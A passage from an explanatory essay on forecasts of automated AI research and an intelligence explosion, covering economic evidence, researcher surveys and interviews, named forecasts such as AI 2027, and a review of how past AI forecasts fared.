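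Skill drops off quickly outside such conditions, even within AI research. Naam compares METR's coding test with OpenAI's records of its own research. On METR's test, Claude Mythos Preview completes 80 percent of tasks that take a person three hours. In OpenAI's records, models working without human help reached 80 percent only on tasks of about 15 minutes. The models and tasks differ, so the twelvefold gap is only a rough guide. But if a benchmark exaggerates how much unaided work AI can do at an AI company, it probably exaggerates more for a law firm or a warehouse.

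Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which Ivan Yotzov and others asked more than 5,000 executives about AI's effects on their firms. Nine in ten said it had had no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, which implies slightly fewer workers.

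A gain of 1.4 percent over three years is a little under half a percentage point a year. That is slightly more than steam added to British productivity growth in its best decades and about a quarter of what information technology added in the United States in the late 1990s. So the executives expect AI to have roughly the effect of an ordinary general-purpose technology in its early years. They may be wrong, because much of the period they were asked about came before AI agents could do long tasks, and the head of a firm may not know how its staff use AI. Still, it would be surprising if nine in ten firms reported no effect in an economy on the edge of explosive growth.

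In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. According to Jones's slides, there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, and when a machine takes over one part, the rest can become more valuable. Jones contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers, whose wages he expects to fall because a self-driving car would do the whole job.

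Output statistics may also miss some of AI's benefits. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments that asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers imply that users gain substantially more than AI companies earn. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which broadly accepts Jones's forecast, suggests that AI's contribution to health could matter more than its effect on growth. If AI-assisted research gave people decades of extra healthy life, few would mind that the economy was still growing at 2 percent.

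In *Beware arguments from cost disease*, Coey (2025) argues more generally that slow overall growth is compatible with radical change in large parts of the economy. Computers, for example, changed how most offices work while American growth stayed close to its long-run average. Anyone asking whether AI will be transformative therefore has to say whether they mean its effect on growth rates or on daily life. There is much better evidence for slow growth than for daily life staying the same.

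### How gains might spread

Even if AI's narrow capabilities advance rapidly, the wider economy may lag. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on what share of each efficiency gain reaches them and whether that share is falling.

Suppose the narrow loop has a strength of 1.2, so that algorithms improve faster and faster, but each 1 percent gain in efficiency weakens the effect of further gains on broad capabilities by 0.3 percent. The figure for the wider economy is then 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9, so broad capabilities grow more and more slowly while narrow ones accelerate. This could happen if AI companies had plenty of problems with checkable answers to train on but little good data about nursing or management.

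Data could eventually spread the gains to the wider economy. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines learn tasks from data that people produce by working, and data about one task help with similar ones. Machines quickly take over a core of closely related industries, while the rest of the economy still runs mainly on human labour because little of the data is relevant there. But data keep accumulating and never wear out, so growth in the model eventually explodes, though it can be disappointing for years before that. It is uncertain whether data about human work keep their value once the work has changed.

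Better ways of checking results would help as well. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is the cost of human verification, not the cost of automation. If a machine drafts a contract in a minute but a lawyer needs an hour to check that it is safe to sign, the client still waits an hour. A proof checker solved this problem for mathematics. Nothing comparable exists for most legal, medical or managerial decisions, where people may learn only years later whether a choice was good. AI systems could check one another's work, but someone would first have to establish that the checkers were reliable.

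AI could cause harm before it transforms the economy. Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI, because nearly every link has to improve before output rises much, but an attacker needs to break only one. By his formula, a model that was superhuman at software engineering and mediocre at everything else would add perhaps 1 or 2 percent to the economy. An attacker could also use it to break into a bank or a laboratory that works with dangerous viruses.

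## What experts expect and how well they have forecast

Nobody has measured the feedback loops well enough to settle whether AI progress will keep accelerating, so several groups have asked people who build or study AI what they expect. The answers may reflect experience that no formal model includes, but they also depend on who agreed to answer and how the question was worded.

### The large survey of AI researchers

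AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) received replies from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15 percent of those contacted. Nearly 900 of them answered one of three questions about an intelligence explosion.

One question was about the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Researchers estimated the chance that this argument was broadly correct.

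| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of 299 researchers |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 23% |

These researchers' answers don't clearly support either side. The question also leaves out how likely AI is to do nearly all research, and because it uses the word "could", someone who thinks an explosion is possible but improbable can still agree.

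For the other two questions, researchers had to assume that machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median researcher gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of that point, and an 80 percent chance that it would within thirty. The median chance of machines vastly better than people at all professions was 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty.

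Wording had a large effect elsewhere in the survey. Researchers collectively gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When asked about every *occupation* instead, they gave 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, mostly from leading AI companies and universities. Twenty of the researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

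Of the 25 researchers interviewed, 23 were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion, or at least speculating about one, as the natural result of automating AI research, which is much weaker than predicting one. Researchers doubted explosive growth on technical grounds in 16 interviews, and a shortage of computing power came up in 11. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

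The study's definition of an explosion adds to the uncertainty. It describes each AI building the next "faster and better than the last time", but calls the result exponential growth, which only requires a constant growth rate. Calling something a severe risk also doesn't imply that it is likely. Someone who gives an explosion a one-in-ten chance may still worry about it most, and in 18 interviews the concern was that automated research would make other dangers from AI worse.

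Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One company researcher said that people inside had seen earlier objections proved wrong. An academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that believers tend to join AI companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. Both groups therefore have social reasons for their views, but the company researchers also have information that outsiders lack.

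Field and colleagues did not intend their sample to be representative. They invited 182 people, found seven of their participants through publications on the subject, and recruited ten through contacts and recommendations. They did ask participants to suggest people who would disagree with them, and they claim no consensus. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop in July 2025, describes a similar split. Some observers saw the use of AI in research as a step towards full automation, and others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

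Later evidence does support one judgement from the interviews. Fifteen researchers distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. A year later, the agents in the shadow evaluations ran hundreds of experiments competently but made poor choices about what to pursue.

### A forecast with a precise threshold

In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute put a more exact question to eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. They asked for numerical estimates about *effective compute*, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a model uses twice the compute and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

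The experts gave a median chance of 20 percent, and the superforecasters 8 percent, that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it grew tenfold a year in those six years (an invented figure), or a millionfold in total, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years to match that.

Both groups then supposed that AI already outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration rose to 18 percent, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5 percent. Much of the original gap apparently came from disagreement about whether AI would become that good at research. Even if it did, both groups thought a threefold acceleration unlikely, which fits the view that research needs more than skilled labour. The experts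 put the probability above 50 percent only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

The groups disagreed far more about the wider world. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median probability was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap, so people can evidently agree about the speed of AI progress and still disagree about how much it will affect the world.

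There were 18 participants, so replacing one or two of them could have changed these medians a good deal. METR calls the results suggestive and says that its experts, only one of whom had a doctorate in computer science, do not represent AI experts in general.

### Forecasts with names and dates

Some of the best-known forecasts come from people inside AI companies. In May, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that the chance was 60 percent or more that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor, with no human involved, by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports his estimate for 2027 as 30 percent.

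This forecast is about autonomy, so it could come true without any acceleration. A system that built a slightly better successor, slowly and at great expense, would be enough.

Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls the company's warnings partly "a positioning play", since it has built its brand on being responsible. OpenAI has an interest too. It says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express, but a company can set such a target without expecting to meet it.

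Concern extends beyond the companies, however. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other academics wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* with Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Co-writing the paper shows that they take the possibility seriously, but not how likely they think it is.

The most detailed forecast is the *AI 2027* scenario, which Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI begins 2027 doing research tasks under human direction, then runs whole research programmes, and finally improves itself faster than people can follow.

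Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year for this, and that his median had already moved to 2028 before publication. Many readers instead took 2027 to be the year by which the team thought it would probably happen. The ranges were also wide. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), one model had a median of 2027 for an AI that outperforms human programmers, with an 80 percent interval from 2025 to 2039. A revision the next month moved the median to 2029 and the upper end of the interval to 2052.

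The forecasts have kept moving.

- In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), changes to the modelling mattered more than new evidence.
- In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.
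- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made their dates slightly earlier again.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that 2027 would probably bring an AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than the best human researchers.

The last change was mostly a response to METR's study of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 percent. They had moved their dates later in the December model largely because they now expected less speedup from AI before full automation, so that revision seems to have made their forecast of the speedup worse.

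Lifland and colleagues' new forecast may be an overreaction. If METR's lower multiple of 1.4 is right and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the speedup from AI is only about 1.3. They support their date with several extrapolations, but most start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's reports about its own staff and work. If those are too high, the extrapolations that rely on them will all be wrong in the same direction.

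Even some people who expect very fast progress are more cautious. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that others are treating a possibility as the baseline. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most alarmed forecasters as a small group whose premises remain hotly contested. When people who read the same reports and use similar models all change their minds in the same week, that is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements.

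### How the forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are difficult tests of mathematics and programming.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
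| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

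Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what company leaders said would take six months took between six and 18. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their forecasts, but on this record ignoring them would have been a mistake.

The misses are less independent than they look in a table. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd says that many of his early forecasts were too slow because he was unsure whether the faster trend would last. A wrong guess about the trend would throw off the forecasts for almost every benchmark. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss. Epoch AI looked at a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close. This is compatible with Todd's misses, since an error in the growth rate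 has little effect after one year but a large effect after two.

Superforecasters have not always predicted the slowest progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037. If Todd is right that AI will reach about six hours on this measure by the end of 2026, all three dates are probably too late.

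Forecasts about autonomy have a different record. After the December revision, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quoted the *AI 2027* team as saying that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. Todd cites their later estimate that events had moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, although revenue was well ahead. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This does not contradict the scenario, which did not have AI running research programmes before 2027, but its central prediction remains untested.

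METR's pilot and its November study of Anthropic used different measures, so the November result does not necessarily refute the pilot's low odds. In the pilot, METR asked about effective compute over two years, compared with 2018 to 2024, while in the November study it measured benchmark scores over about one year, compared with March 2024 to October 2025.

The difference in baselines makes the recent pace look slower than it would by the pilot's standard. The industry's pace nearly doubled in 2024, and combining that with METR's lower multiple of 1.4 gives a pace roughly 2.7 times that of the years before. If benchmark points track effective compute, that is close to the pilot's threshold, but the pace would have to last two years. It would count even if AI had not caused it. An event that people gave a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five.

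### Why being too slow before does not settle the next forecast

Forecasters can be badly wrong about benchmarks even when progress is steady, so having underestimated AI's mathematics does not show that they are also underestimating an intelligence explosion. Todd admits that he failed to appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark can be as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. Anyone who expects each rise to add the same number of points as the last will be surprised repeatedly, even if progress does not accelerate.

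The worst misses were also in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for AI companies at the end of 2026 may be too high. So the record does not support speeding up every AI forecast by the same amount.

How much the forecasting record should change someone's mind depends on why they doubted an intelligence explosion. Someone who thought machines would be unable to do original mathematics or useful research for decades has lost their main reason for doubt. Those who expect a shortage of chips to limit experiments, or good ideas to get harder to find faster than AI improves, have learned much less, because the highest score yet on a mathematics test is weak evidence about either.
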